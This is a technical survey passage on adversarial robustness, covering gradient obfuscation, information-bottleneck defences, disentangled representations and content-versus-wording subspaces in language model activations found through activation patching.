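Gradient obfuscation means that a model's gradients don't lead an attacker to adversarial examples that exist. The gradients may be close to zero, change erratically from point to point, or contain random noise. Gradient-based attacks then fail and the model looks robust, though another attack may succeed easily. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits Athalye and colleagues with discovering this false security.

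Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of it, which Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, summarise:

- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients works better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples.
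- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

A model can avoid all five and still appear robust only because of obfuscation. Popovic and colleagues tested a defence that passed the checklist and adds random noise to a network's weights during both training and use. They applied it to adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. Under a ten-step attack, the network without noise was right 50.9% of the time and one with noise 60.6%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had kept the first attack from finding some adversarial examples, and it made the network slightly less robust than the one without noise.

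### The re-evaluation of bottleneck models

On MNIST, Korshunova and colleagues first confirmed that VIB models did much better than an ordinary network under the one-step fast gradient sign method. But the accuracy stayed above 10% even with a budget of 0.5, when a strong attack would have reduced it to 10% or less. That budget is half the range from black to white, so an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing among the ten digits.

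They next used projected gradient descent with 40 steps and a maximum perturbation of 0.2, and repeated it from different random starting points. With more restarts, the accuracy of the VIB models fell to zero, because the extra searches found adversarial examples that a single search often missed.

The ordinary 20-step attack also gave implausible results on CIFAR-10, where some undefended networks were more accurate than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for an adversarially trained network. When Korshunova and colleagues combined stronger attacks, including two from AutoAttack, with up to 200 steps and ten restarts, the undefended networks' accuracy fell to zero. The CEB models' accuracy varied widely between random seeds, and the best model reached 15.8%, compared with more than 90% on unattacked images.

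In plots around a test image, the loss of that best CEB model was flat over large regions. The gradient there was of little use for finding adversarial examples, which may be why the weaker attacks failed. Korshunova and colleagues add that the bottleneck loss doesn't penalise mistakes on perturbed images, so the decision boundary can lie close to the data.

The results were "inconclusive" on whether bottlenecks help at all. The gains on MNIST disappeared under restarts, but some CEB models on CIFAR-10 did clearly better than the undefended networks. The variation between seeds went unexplained. An imperfect attack may account for part of the remaining 15.8%.

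Training may also fail to find the minimal representation that the theory describes. Korshunova and colleagues built a problem with two features, in which the sign of $x_1$ always gives the label and the sign of $x_2$ gives it 90% of the time. The magnitude of $x_1$ goes up to 10, and that of $x_2$ only up to 1. A sufficient representation needs only one bit, the sign of $x_1$, and reversing that sign usually takes a large change. A simple VIB classifier still used $x_2$, so moving $x_2$ by 1 was enough to cause many errors. Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, such as the approximate loss and the training algorithm, but don't settle on one.

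### Later tests

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) cites this re-evaluation and proposes a VIB model that adds noise to its internal features and is designed to separate an image's content from its style. The table gives accuracy under projected gradient descent with 20 steps. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothes.

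| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 0% |
| VIB | 41.8% | 4.0% |
| VIB with content separated from style | 53.7% | 14.1% |
| Adversarial training | 69.8% | 41.9% |

Adversarial training clearly performed better on both data sets. The VIB figures are probably too high, since restarts had already made this kind of attack much stronger on MNIST. Extra noise in the features makes the gradients even noisier, and the experiment by Popovic and colleagues shows that noisy gradients can easily be mistaken for robustness.

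Evaluation standards have since become stricter. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the AutoAttack researchers tested more than 50 defended models and found that accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. The 2025 review of automated driving calls testing with AutoAttack an unwritten rule for new defences.

Adversarial training remains the usual standard of comparison for bottleneck methods. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) studies how a bottleneck affects the balance between accuracy on attacked and unattacked images, and it cites a survey that ranks adversarial training as the strongest baseline defence. Showing convincingly that compression alone makes a classifier robust would require many attack restarts, gradients averaged over the encoder's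 noise, at least one attack that uses no gradients, and results for several random seeds.

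## Disentangled representations

Disentanglement keeps the nuisance information that the methods in the last section try to remove. It organizes the representation so that different coordinates or blocks correspond to different factors of variation in the data. A readout can then use only the blocks relevant to its task.

Suppose a program draws objects that vary in shape $s$, colour $c$ and position $p$, each described by one number, and the task is to name the shape. An encoder that outputs $(s, c, p)$ is disentangled, but one that outputs $(s, c+p, c-p)$ is not, because recolouring the object changes two coordinates. The second encoder is just as good for naming shapes, since a classifier that reads only the first coordinate is exactly invariant to colour and position. Nuisance invariance requires only separating shape from the other factors, while disentanglement also requires separating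 colour from position.

An encoder that outputs $(s+c, s-c, p)$ mixes shape $s$ with colour $c$, so neither of its first two coordinates is invariant to colour. A readout can still add them to get $2s$, so the whole classifier can be invariant to colour if the readout learns to do this.

Some researchers use "disentangling" to mean separating the nuisances and throwing them away. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) prefer to keep them, because the designer of a general-purpose representation doesn't know which factors later tasks will treat as nuisances. For example, colour is a nuisance when the task is to name shapes, but it is the label when the task is to sort objects by colour.

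### Independence and one factor per coordinate

One definition is statistical. It calls a representation disentangled if its coordinates are independent over the whole population of inputs. The total correlation measures how far a representation is from this ideal:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(p(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j p(z_j)\Big).$$

It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent.

A more common definition requires a change in one factor to change only one coordinate. An encoder can satisfy one definition but not the other. If most of the curved objects in a data set are yellow, then shape and colour are dependent, and so are the coordinates of an encoder that outputs $(s, c, p)$. Conversely, coordinates can be independent even though each mixes several factors, as in the example of rotated Gaussian factors below.

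### Disentanglement as symmetry

Higgins and colleagues base their definition on transformations of the world. Their example is a grid on which one object can step left, right, up or down and can change colour in steps around a colour wheel. An object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. These changes form a group that splits into three subgroups, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes:

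$$G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c.$$

A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it is equivariant to all of these changes and divides into three parts, each changed only by its own subgroup. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) applies the same definition to a world where one subgroup moves an object and another resizes it.

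Each part of a disentangled representation may have several coordinates. For a grid that is $N$ cells wide and wraps around at the edges, the pair $(\cos(2\pi x/N), \sin(2\pi x/N))$ represents one factor, the horizontal position $x$. A step to the right rotates this pair by $360/N$ degrees, even when the step wraps around from the last cell to the first. When Higgins and colleagues trained a model on images of such a grid, it learned roughly one straight-line coordinate per factor. This kept the factors separate but lost the wrap-around, because a step off the edge moves the coordinate from one end of its range to the other.

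The definition also rules out some separations that seem natural, such as splitting an object's orientation into one part for each of the three axes. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing the turns in the opposite order, so rotations in three dimensions don't split into independent subgroups for the three axes. A disentangled representation therefore has to store orientation as a single block.

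Higgins and colleagues take the split of the group as given, which leaves much of the problem open. If the grid has as many columns as the colour wheel has steps, the horizontal moves and colour changes also split into "step right and advance the colour by one" and "advance the colour by one". Under that split, the coordinates $x$ and $c - x$ are disentangled, although $c - x$ mixes colour with position. Higgins and colleagues call such a split unnatural and suggest that a system could find the natural one by acting in the world.

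### The beta-VAE

Most attempts to learn disentangled representations without labels start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over representations, and its decoder $p(x\mid z)$ tries to reconstruct the image from a sample. The beta-VAE, which Irina Higgins and other co-authors introduced in 2017, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

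where $p(z)$ is usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. With $\beta = 1$ this is an ordinary VAE. The penalty is the same as in the variational information bottleneck, but the model has to reconstruct the image instead of predicting a label.

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, show why a larger $\beta$ might encourage disentanglement. Averaged over the data, the penalty splits into three parts:

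$$I(x;z) + \mathrm{TC}(z) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

Raising $\beta$ lowers the total correlation, but it also penalises all information about the image in the latent code, so the reconstructions get worse. A variant, the $\beta$-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation by $\beta$, which degrades the reconstructions less.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Independent coordinates need not correspond to the real factors. Suppose colour $c$ and position $p$ are independent standard Gaussians, and a program $F(c,p)$ draws the image. Now rotate the two factors by 45 degrees:

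$$c' = \frac{c+p}{\sqrt2}, \qquad p' = \frac{p-c}{\sqrt2}.$$

The rotated variables $c'$ and $p'$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second program that takes $(c',p')$, undoes the rotation and calls $F$ produces the same images with the same frequencies, so nobody can tell from the images alone which program made them. Yet an encoder that outputs $(c,p)$ is perfectly disentangled if the first program made the images and completely entangled if the second did.

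*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem extends beyond Gaussian factors. For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one. For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate the pair as above, and convert the results back to uniform variables. The factors $(0.8, 0.5)$ then become about $(0.72, 0.28)$.

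Learning is still possible if the method favours certain solutions and the data match that preference. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences inductive biases and argue that researchers should state them openly.

### A test of more than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether existing methods had useful biases in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 combinations. The images showed simple shapes, cars or toys, and their true factors were known.

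The evaluation used six disentanglement scores. One of them, the mutual information gap (MIG), is the normalised difference between how much information the best and second-best coordinates contain about a factor. The gap for colour is large for the encoder that outputs $(c,p)$ but zero for the one that outputs $(c',p')$, because $c'$ and $p'$ are equally informative about colour.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A good seed often made up for a poor penalty strength, so that the run beat others with a better penalty strength but a worse seed. Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs.

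Settings that worked well on one data set were little help on another. Locatello and colleagues chose settings by their score on one data set and retrained with a new seed. The retrained model was at least as good as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when the data set and score stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the score was different as well.

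The penalties made the coordinates of random samples from the encoder less correlated, as intended. But users normally take the mean of $q(z\mid x)$ as the representation. The coordinates of this mean generally became more correlated as the penalty grew, except with a method that penalises this correlation directly.

The disentanglement scores are imperfect. In the original study, all but one were correlated with each other, but more strongly on some data sets than on others. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

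Locatello and colleagues compared classifiers' accuracy after 100 and 10,000 training examples and found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They caution that their models rarely achieved good disentanglement, so better models might give a different result. Later work by Van Steenkiste and colleagues, cited in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* (Ness, Marijan and Bose, 2023), did find this benefit on abstract visual reasoning tasks.

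### Auxiliary variables

A representation is identifiable from data if all solutions that fit the data are the same up to specified changes, such as reordering the coordinates. Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) studies when independent factors $z$ are identifiable from images $x = F(z)$. They are not identifiable without further information.

An auxiliary variable $u$ that the learner observes, such as a time stamp or the collection an image came from, can make the factors identifiable. This requires the factors to be independent for each value of $u$ and their distribution to change with $u$ in a sufficiently varied way.

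The rotated colour and position show how this helps. Suppose both factors have variance 1 in one collection, but in another colour has variance 4 while position still has variance 1. The rotated factors $c'$ and $p'$ are independent in the first collection, but their covariance in the second is $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$. A learner that requires independence within each collection can therefore reject them. The only linear mixtures that are independent in both collections are reordered or rescaled versions of $c$ and $p$. If both variances had quadrupled, the rotated factors would also have been independent in both. Ruling out nonlinear mixtures requires more variation than this example has.

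### Separating content from style

Image augmentation provides another kind of extra information. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors into content, which an augmentation leaves alone, and style, which it may change. The original image and its augmented copy are

$$x = F(\text{content}, \text{style}), \qquad \tilde x = F(\text{content}, \text{new style}).$$

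The factors need not be independent, and content may influence style. In the earlier data set, for instance, an object's shape could affect its colour. Each augmentation may also change only some of the style factors.

They prove that, under suitable conditions, training on such pairs identifies the content block up to an invertible map. In one version of the result, an encoder is trained to give both images the same representation while spreading the representations of different images as widely as possible. The first objective removes style, because any dependence on style would make the two representations differ. The second prevents the encoder from giving every image the same output or dropping part of the content. Contrastive learning, a popular way of training encoders without labels, approximately optimizes both objectives.

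The augmentations determine what counts as content. If they shift the object but never recolour it, colour belongs to the content block along with shape, and the encoder may mix the two arbitrarily. A readout that should depend only on shape must still be trained to separate it from colour.

This gives exact invariance to the style changes that the augmentations cover, but the proof applies only to images that $F$ can produce. Those images form a surface with as many dimensions as there are factors, usually far fewer than the number of pixels. An attacker who changes individual pixels can move an image off this surface, and the theorem doesn't constrain the encoder there. Even on the surface, the invertible map may be very steep, so a small change in content can cause a large change in the representation.

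### Recovering a concept subspace

In the linear model of Tang and colleagues, several related tasks are enough to identify the concept subspace. Task $t$ has outputs $y = \langle U\beta_t, x\rangle$ plus noise that is uncorrelated with the input. The inputs have mean zero and a known, invertible covariance $\Lambda$. The average of input times output within a task is

$$m_t = \mathbb{E}[xy \mid t] = \Lambda U\beta_t,$$

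so multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ gives $U\beta_t$, a vector in the concept subspace. If $r$ tasks have linearly independent $\beta_t$, their vectors span the whole $r$-dimensional subspace. When the $\beta_t$ come from a Gaussian distribution, any $r$ tasks meet this condition with probability 1.

For example, suppose the first two of three input coordinates span the concept subspace, and the third is a nuisance coordinate. All three have variance 1, and the third has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. A task with weights $(1,2,0)$ gives $m_1 = (1, 2, 0.6)$, and one with weights $(3,1,0)$ gives $m_2 = (3, 1, 1.8)$. Both vectors point partly in the nuisance direction because of the correlation. Multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ removes that part and recovers the two weight vectors, which span the concept subspace.

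The learner has to know which examples belong to the same task. If the $\beta_t$ average to zero, as Tang and colleagues assume, the average of $xy$ over all tasks is zero, so it gives no information about the subspace.

The two weight vectors determine the plane but not which directions in it correspond to the real concepts. For any rotation $R$ of the $r$ coordinates, replacing $U$ with $\tilde U = UR$ and $\beta_t$ with $\tilde\beta_t = R^\top\beta_t$ leaves the outputs unchanged.

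### Why a rotation doesn't matter for invariance

This remaining ambiguity is harmless for nuisance invariance. For any direction $v$,

$$\tilde U^\top v = R^\top U^\top v,$$

and since a rotation sends only the zero vector to zero, $\tilde U^\top v = 0$ exactly when $U^\top v = 0$. The two encoders therefore ignore the same directions. A readout of $\tilde U^\top x$ can also undo the rotation first, so both encoders allow the same set of classifiers.

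The rotation must stay inside the concept subspace, because a rotation that mixes concept coordinates with nuisance coordinates, such as shape with colour, changes which directions the encoder ignores.

The concept subspace must also be exact. Errors in estimating $m_t$ from a finite sample tilt the subspace slightly. If it tilts one degree towards some nuisance direction, a step of length 100 in that direction moves the concept coordinates by about 1.7. This is another source of leakage, besides the one in ridge regression on the whole input.

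For the same reason, disentangling the coordinates within the concept subspace can't by itself make a classifier robust. Rotating the representation and undoing the rotation in the readout can lower the mutual information gap from its maximum to zero, but it doesn't change the classifier's output on any input, attacked or not. Disentanglement may still matter in practice if it changes which readout training finds, or if people want to inspect and correct individual concepts. For example, a doctor can't easily correct a coordinate that combines bone spurs with narrowed joints.

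### Disentanglement scores and attacks on VAEs

Willetts and colleagues tested whether the penalties used for disentanglement make VAEs harder to attack. Their attacker adds a distortion $\delta$ to an image so that its representation resembles that of a target image $x_t$, by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z\mid x_t)\big) + \lambda\|\delta\|_2.$$

A low final value means the attack succeeded. For each pair of images, they used 50 values of $\lambda$, ranging from about one millionth to one million.

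Penalising total correlation made the attacks less successful on pictures of simple shapes, chairs and faces, although the benefit often shrank when the penalty was very large. But across models with $\beta$ from 1 to 10 and 8 or 32 coordinates, a higher MIG, which measures disentanglement, did not consistently go with a less successful attack.

Willetts and colleagues attribute the benefit to smoothness. The penalty makes the encoder noisier, so the distributions for different images overlap and neighbouring representations have to decode to similar images. They state that they are not claiming disentangled representations should be more robust.

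They also trained classifiers on the representations. The Seatbelt-VAE in the table is their own model. It has several layers of latent variables and penalises the total correlation of the top layer.

| Encoder | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| $\beta$-TCVAE | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

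The improvement under this attack is large, but stronger attacks probably exist. This one distorts an image to match the representation of one image with a different label, whereas an attack on the classifier's own loss could succeed with any wrong label. The size of the distortion is also penalized, with $\lambda = 1$, but not capped, so the accuracies aren't comparable with results at a fixed budget such as 8/255.

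### Causal and confounding signals

Ness and colleagues report a strong link between disentanglement and robustness, which seems to contradict this result, but they measured a coarser kind of disentanglement. The networks they studied split the representation into a causal signal and a confounding signal, meant to describe the object and features such as background and lighting, respectively. They measured separation as 1 minus the distance correlation between the two signals, a measure of dependence that is zero only if they are independent. This score doesn't measure whether the factors within either signal are separate from each other.

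They trained four network designs on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for 12 models in total. They attacked each model with seven settings of the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also tries to keep the perturbation small. The iterative attacks took 20 or 40 steps. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 1.0 for the $\ell_2$ attacks.

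Their headline correlation of 0.82 is between separation and a smaller drop in accuracy under attack. Separation's correlation with accuracy under attack itself was only 0.43 and not statistically significant. The CIFAR-10 results show why the two correlations differ.

| Network | Separation | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 0.93 | 35.1% | 23.3% | No |
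| CausalAdv | 0.85 | 80.5% | 45.4% | Yes |
| DICE | 0.33 | 79.3% | 39.7% | Yes |
| CaaM | 0.06 | 83.6% | 4.5% | No |

CAMA has the highest separation and the smallest drop in accuracy, but its accuracy was low to begin with. Among the other methods, differences in the drop mostly correlate with whether the method used adversarial training. CausalAdv and DICE both used it, and their accuracy fell by similar amounts, 35.1 and 39.6 points, even though their separation differs greatly. On CIFAR-100, separation was 0.90 for CausalAdv and 0.20 for DICE, and accuracy fell by 28.7 and 29.8 points.

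High separation can also mean that one of the signals contains almost no information, since a signal with no information is independent of everything. CausalAdv's confounding signal on CIFAR-10 had a distance correlation of only 0.09 with the image, and a network trained to reconstruct the image from that signal did hardly better than one given no information about the image.

Ness and colleagues acknowledge that four designs and three fairly simple data sets are too few to draw definite conclusions. The 12 models are also not independent observations, because each design appears three times. During DICE's training on CIFAR-100, they saw separation rise while accuracy under attack fell. A better test would train one design several times with the same attacks and vary only the pressure to separate the signals.

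### Separating robust from non-robust features

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, separate features by how easily an attacker can change them. Their network has two encoders, one for robust features and one for non-robust features, and a shared readout. The readout can use both representations, or only one with the other set to zero.

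Suppose a small perturbation makes the full network classify a cat as a dog. The training method, AAT, then trains the robust encoder's readout to predict "cat" and the non-robust encoder's readout to predict "dog". On unperturbed images, both learn the correct label. An extension, AAT++, also attacks each one separately during training, so the robust part receives ordinary adversarial training as well.

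The table gives results for a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The attacker has full access to the network and targets the robust part.

| Training | Clean, both parts | Clean, robust part | Robust part, $\ell_\infty$ attack | Robust part, $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | – | 90.0% | 39.9% | 84.0% |
| AAT | 95.2% | 91.1% | 21.7% | 81.7% |
| AAT++ | 94.1% | 88.7% | 39.9% | 82.5% |

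Separating the features did not make the robust part more robust than plain adversarial training did. Without the extra attacks, that part was much less robust under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. This agrees with the results for the causal networks, where accuracy under attack depended mostly on adversarial training.

AAT++ has the advantage of keeping the non-robust features for use when no attack is expected. These features were 93.7% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which supports the earlier claim that easily changed features can be highly predictive. But the 94.1% clean accuracy and the 39.9% accuracy under attack come from different readouts, so a user has to choose a readout before knowing whether an image has been altered.

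Wang and colleagues suggest detecting attacks by checking whether the two parts disagree. An attacker who knows about this check can try to push both parts towards the same wrong class. The non-robust part is easy to push, so the check's security would depend mainly on the robust part, whose $\ell_\infty$ robustness was no better than that of an ordinary adversarially trained network.

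## Nuisance directions inside language models

A user can ask a language model the same question in many ways, and the answer shouldn't depend on the wording. A model could achieve this by representing a question's content and wording in separate directions of its activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. If the later layers used only the content directions, rewording the question wouldn't change the answer. Dasgupta and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both looked for such directions and found that content and wording were partly separated.

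### Comparing paraphrases with changes of meaning

Dasgupta and colleagues compare an anchor sentence, such as "What is the official language of France?", with paraphrases and with edits that change its meaning. Some edits are slight, such as asking for the currency instead, and others switch to a new topic, such as the longest river in South America. Each of their 1,400 groups contains one anchor, 20 paraphrases and 20 edits. They use half of the paraphrases and edits to find the directions and the other half to test them.

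Let $\Delta z$ be the change in the final token's vector, at a particular layer, when a variant replaces the anchor. The method computes one matrix from the $n$ paraphrases and another from the $m$ edits:

$$S_{\text{word}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{paraphrases}} \Delta z\,\Delta z^\top, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{edits}} \Delta z\,\Delta z^\top.$$

These are covariance matrices, except that they measure variation around the anchor instead of the average. For a direction $v$, the ratio

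$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{mean}}\,v}{v^\top S_{\text{word}}\,v}$$

is large if changes of meaning move the vector a lot along $v$ and paraphrases move it little. The directions that rank highest by this ratio are solutions of the generalized eigenvalue problem

$$S_{\text{mean}}\,v = \lambda\, S_{\text{word}}\,v.$$

Dasgupta and colleagues keep the directions with the largest $\lambda$, usually 32 of them, and call their span the invariant subspace. Everything perpendicular to it is the nuisance subspace. Any activation is the sum of an invariant component and a nuisance component.

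For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and

$$S_{\text{word}} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \begin{pmatrix}8&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Edits vary most along the direction $(0.82, 0.57)$, but paraphrases also vary a lot there, so the ratio of edit variance to paraphrase variance is only 3.6. The ratio is highest along $(1,4)$, where it is 6, since $S_{\text{mean}}(1,4)^\top = (24,24)^\top = 6\,S_{\text{word}}(1,4)^\top$. The other solution to this generalized eigenvalue problem is $(1,-1)$, with a ratio of 1.

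If we keep only $(1,4)$, the nuisance subspace is the perpendicular direction, $(4,-1)$. This direction contains 76% of the variation due to paraphrases, but also 46% of the variation due to changes of meaning. So the best direction for detecting meaning can still leave much of the meaning in the nuisance subspace.

Most of the models that Dasgupta and colleagues studied have activations with 4,096 coordinates, but ten paraphrases can span at most ten dimensions. The ratio would be infinite for any direction along which the edits move the activation and the paraphrases don't, so the method adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $S_{\text{word}}$. A direction may therefore rank high only because these ten paraphrases happened not to move the activation along it. Ten edits also give at most ten directions with a nonzero $\lambda$, so when the method uses 32 directions, at least 22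 carry no information about meaning. This may be why the results hardly changed between 10 and 32 directions.

### Swapping the two components

To test what each component does, Dasgupta and colleagues replace one component of the anchor's activation with the same component from another sentence, the donor. The remaining layers then run as usual. If $h_a$ and $h_d$ are the anchor's and donor's activations, swapping the invariant component gives

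$$h' = h_a + \big(h_d^{\text{inv}} - h_a^{\text{inv}}\big).$$

The table shows the resulting KL divergence between the original and new probabilities for the next token. The nine models have between 4 and 16 billion parameters and include Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Swapped component | Donor | Llama-3-8B | Range over nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Paraphrase | 0.040 | 0.034–0.052 |
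| Invariant | Changed meaning | 0.360 | 0.337–0.427 |
| Nuisance | Paraphrase | 0.138 | 0.118–0.149 |
| Nuisance | Changed meaning | 0.114 | 0.109–0.138 |

For scale, suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.040 corresponds to the first probability falling to about 80%, 0.138 to about 68%, and 0.360 to about 50%.

Changing the meaning affects the invariant component about nine times as much as paraphrasing does, which is roughly as hoped. But the output also depends on the nuisance component. In all nine models, swapping in the nuisance component from a paraphrase changed the output about three times as much as swapping in the invariant component. For Llama-3-8B, the mean squared change in the logits was also larger for the nuisance component, at 0.630 versus 0.434.

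Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the nuisance component still contains some meaning, as in the two-dimensional example. But in another test, only 1–2% of the squared distance between the average activations of different groups lay in the nuisance subspace. The wording of a prompt may also legitimately affect the next token. For example, a reply to "Identify the language" may well start differently from a reply to "What is the language", even if both end with "French".

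When the donor sentence came from an unrelated group, swapping in its invariant component gave divergences of 0.97 to 0.99, while swapping in its nuisance component gave 0.01 to 0.11. Oddly, an unrelated sentence's nuisance component usually had less effect than a paraphrase's. This comparison is rough because the figures for unrelated donors come from three example groups.

Each group also has its own invariant subspace, so the directions that reflect wording in the question about French may not do so in a question about bread. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore call their description local, and it doesn't provide a fixed matrix $U$ that could serve as an encoder for every prompt.

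### Patching a concept subspace

Tang and colleagues look for directions that many prompts share. Their prompts contain 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a question of the same kind. The examples are correct in clean prompts, while corrupted prompts keep the format but destroy the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers.

Their main tool is activation patching. They run a model on the clean prompt and save an activation, then run it on the corrupted prompt and put the saved activation in place of the one the model computed. If the correct answer returns, the saved activation must contain information that helps to produce it. Patching can also replace only part of an activation. With a projection $P$ onto the chosen subspace, the new activation is

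$$r' = r_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

In Llama-3-8B, patching the last token's whole activation had almost no effect in the first 15 layers and a large effect only after layer 21. Tang and colleagues chose layer 30. To find the subspace, they computed the covariance between activations on clean prompts and the output weights of the correct answer's first token. They kept the 73 directions that accounted for 98% of the squared covariance.

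| Copied from the clean run | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |

Patching the concept subspace recovers 20.5 of the 26.0 percentage points between 40.0% and the clean prompts' accuracy of 66.0%, or 78.8% of the gap.

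Tang and colleagues used a different measure to test whether any 73 directions would work as well as the learned ones. They took activations from a prompt about one relation, patched them into a prompt about another, and counted how often the model gave the answer for the injected relation. It did so 58.8% of the time when they patched the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% with a subspace learned from an unrelated task, and 2.5% without patching.

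The choice of directions clearly matters, but the test does not show whether they represent the relation or just the answer. The clean run processes the same question, so its activation may already contain the answer by layer 30. The subspace also comes from the answers' output weights. Patching it could therefore copy "Paris" into the corrupted run without copying the rule "give the capital".

An experiment by Tang and colleagues gives some support for the rule. They wrote the same examples as symbols, as ordinary sentences and as questions with answers, then measured how the examples changed the activation. They used silhouette scores, which run from $-1$ to 1, to test whether these changes clustered by relation or by format. In the concept subspace, the changes clustered by relation (0.411) but not by format ($-0.007$). In the remaining directions, they clustered somewhat by format (0.173)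 and very little by relation (0.022).

### Disturbing the other directions

Patching the other 4,023 dimensions restored no accuracy in Llama-3-8B, but the model may still depend on them. If the failure lies elsewhere, patching these dimensions won't fix it, even if the model can't work without them. To test whether the model depends on them, we have to disturb them in a run where the model answers correctly.

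Tang and colleagues added random noise to activations on prompts that the model had answered correctly. When the noise was about twice as long as the activation, accuracy fell to a little over 20% with noise in the concept subspace, and to about two thirds with noise of the same length in the other directions. The model therefore tolerated noise outside the concept subspace much better, although still longer noise destroyed accuracy in both cases.

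If the last layers behaved like the linear classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues studied, the worst disturbance could be about $\sqrt{4023} \approx 63$ times shorter than random noise, or 3% as long as the activation. Tang and colleagues didn't search for this disturbance.

In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the 45-dimensional concept subspace from a clean run raised accuracy from 32.5% to 53.0%, close to the 57.0% on clean prompts. Patching the other 3,539 dimensions lowered accuracy to 21.0%, even though those values also came from a clean run.

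Another experiment suggests that these directions can contain useful information in Llama-3-8B too. Tang and colleagues measured how adding examples to a prompt changed the activation, then injected only the part of this change outside the concept subspace into a run without examples. Accuracy rose from 39% when the change came from one example to 58% when it came from twelve. This is hard to reconcile with the 0% recovery above, especially since they sometimes call that experiment's baseline "zero-shot" instead of "corrupted". The two experiments are almost the same if that baseline had no examples. If it had shuffled examples, these may have misled the model in ways that patching couldn't undo.

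### From activations to prompts

Only a researcher with access to the model can add a vector to an activation. Users change the prompt instead, which usually moves the activations in many directions at once and at every later layer. A rewording leaves the output unchanged only if it moves the activations solely in directions that later layers do not use, or if the model cancels its effects before they reach the output.

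In one model, activations for the same relation and examples in different formats had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in the concept subspace, 0.89 overall and 0.79 in the remaining directions. Even at a similarity of 0.98, two vectors of equal length differ by about a fifth of that length, which could change a classifier's answer if the activation is close to a decision boundary.

Patching can also create activations that no prompt would produce. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a subspace can steer a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Measuring invariance to wording therefore requires rewording prompts and comparing the outputs.

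### Average sensitivity to wording and format

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews studies from 2024 in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompt formats, and by 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

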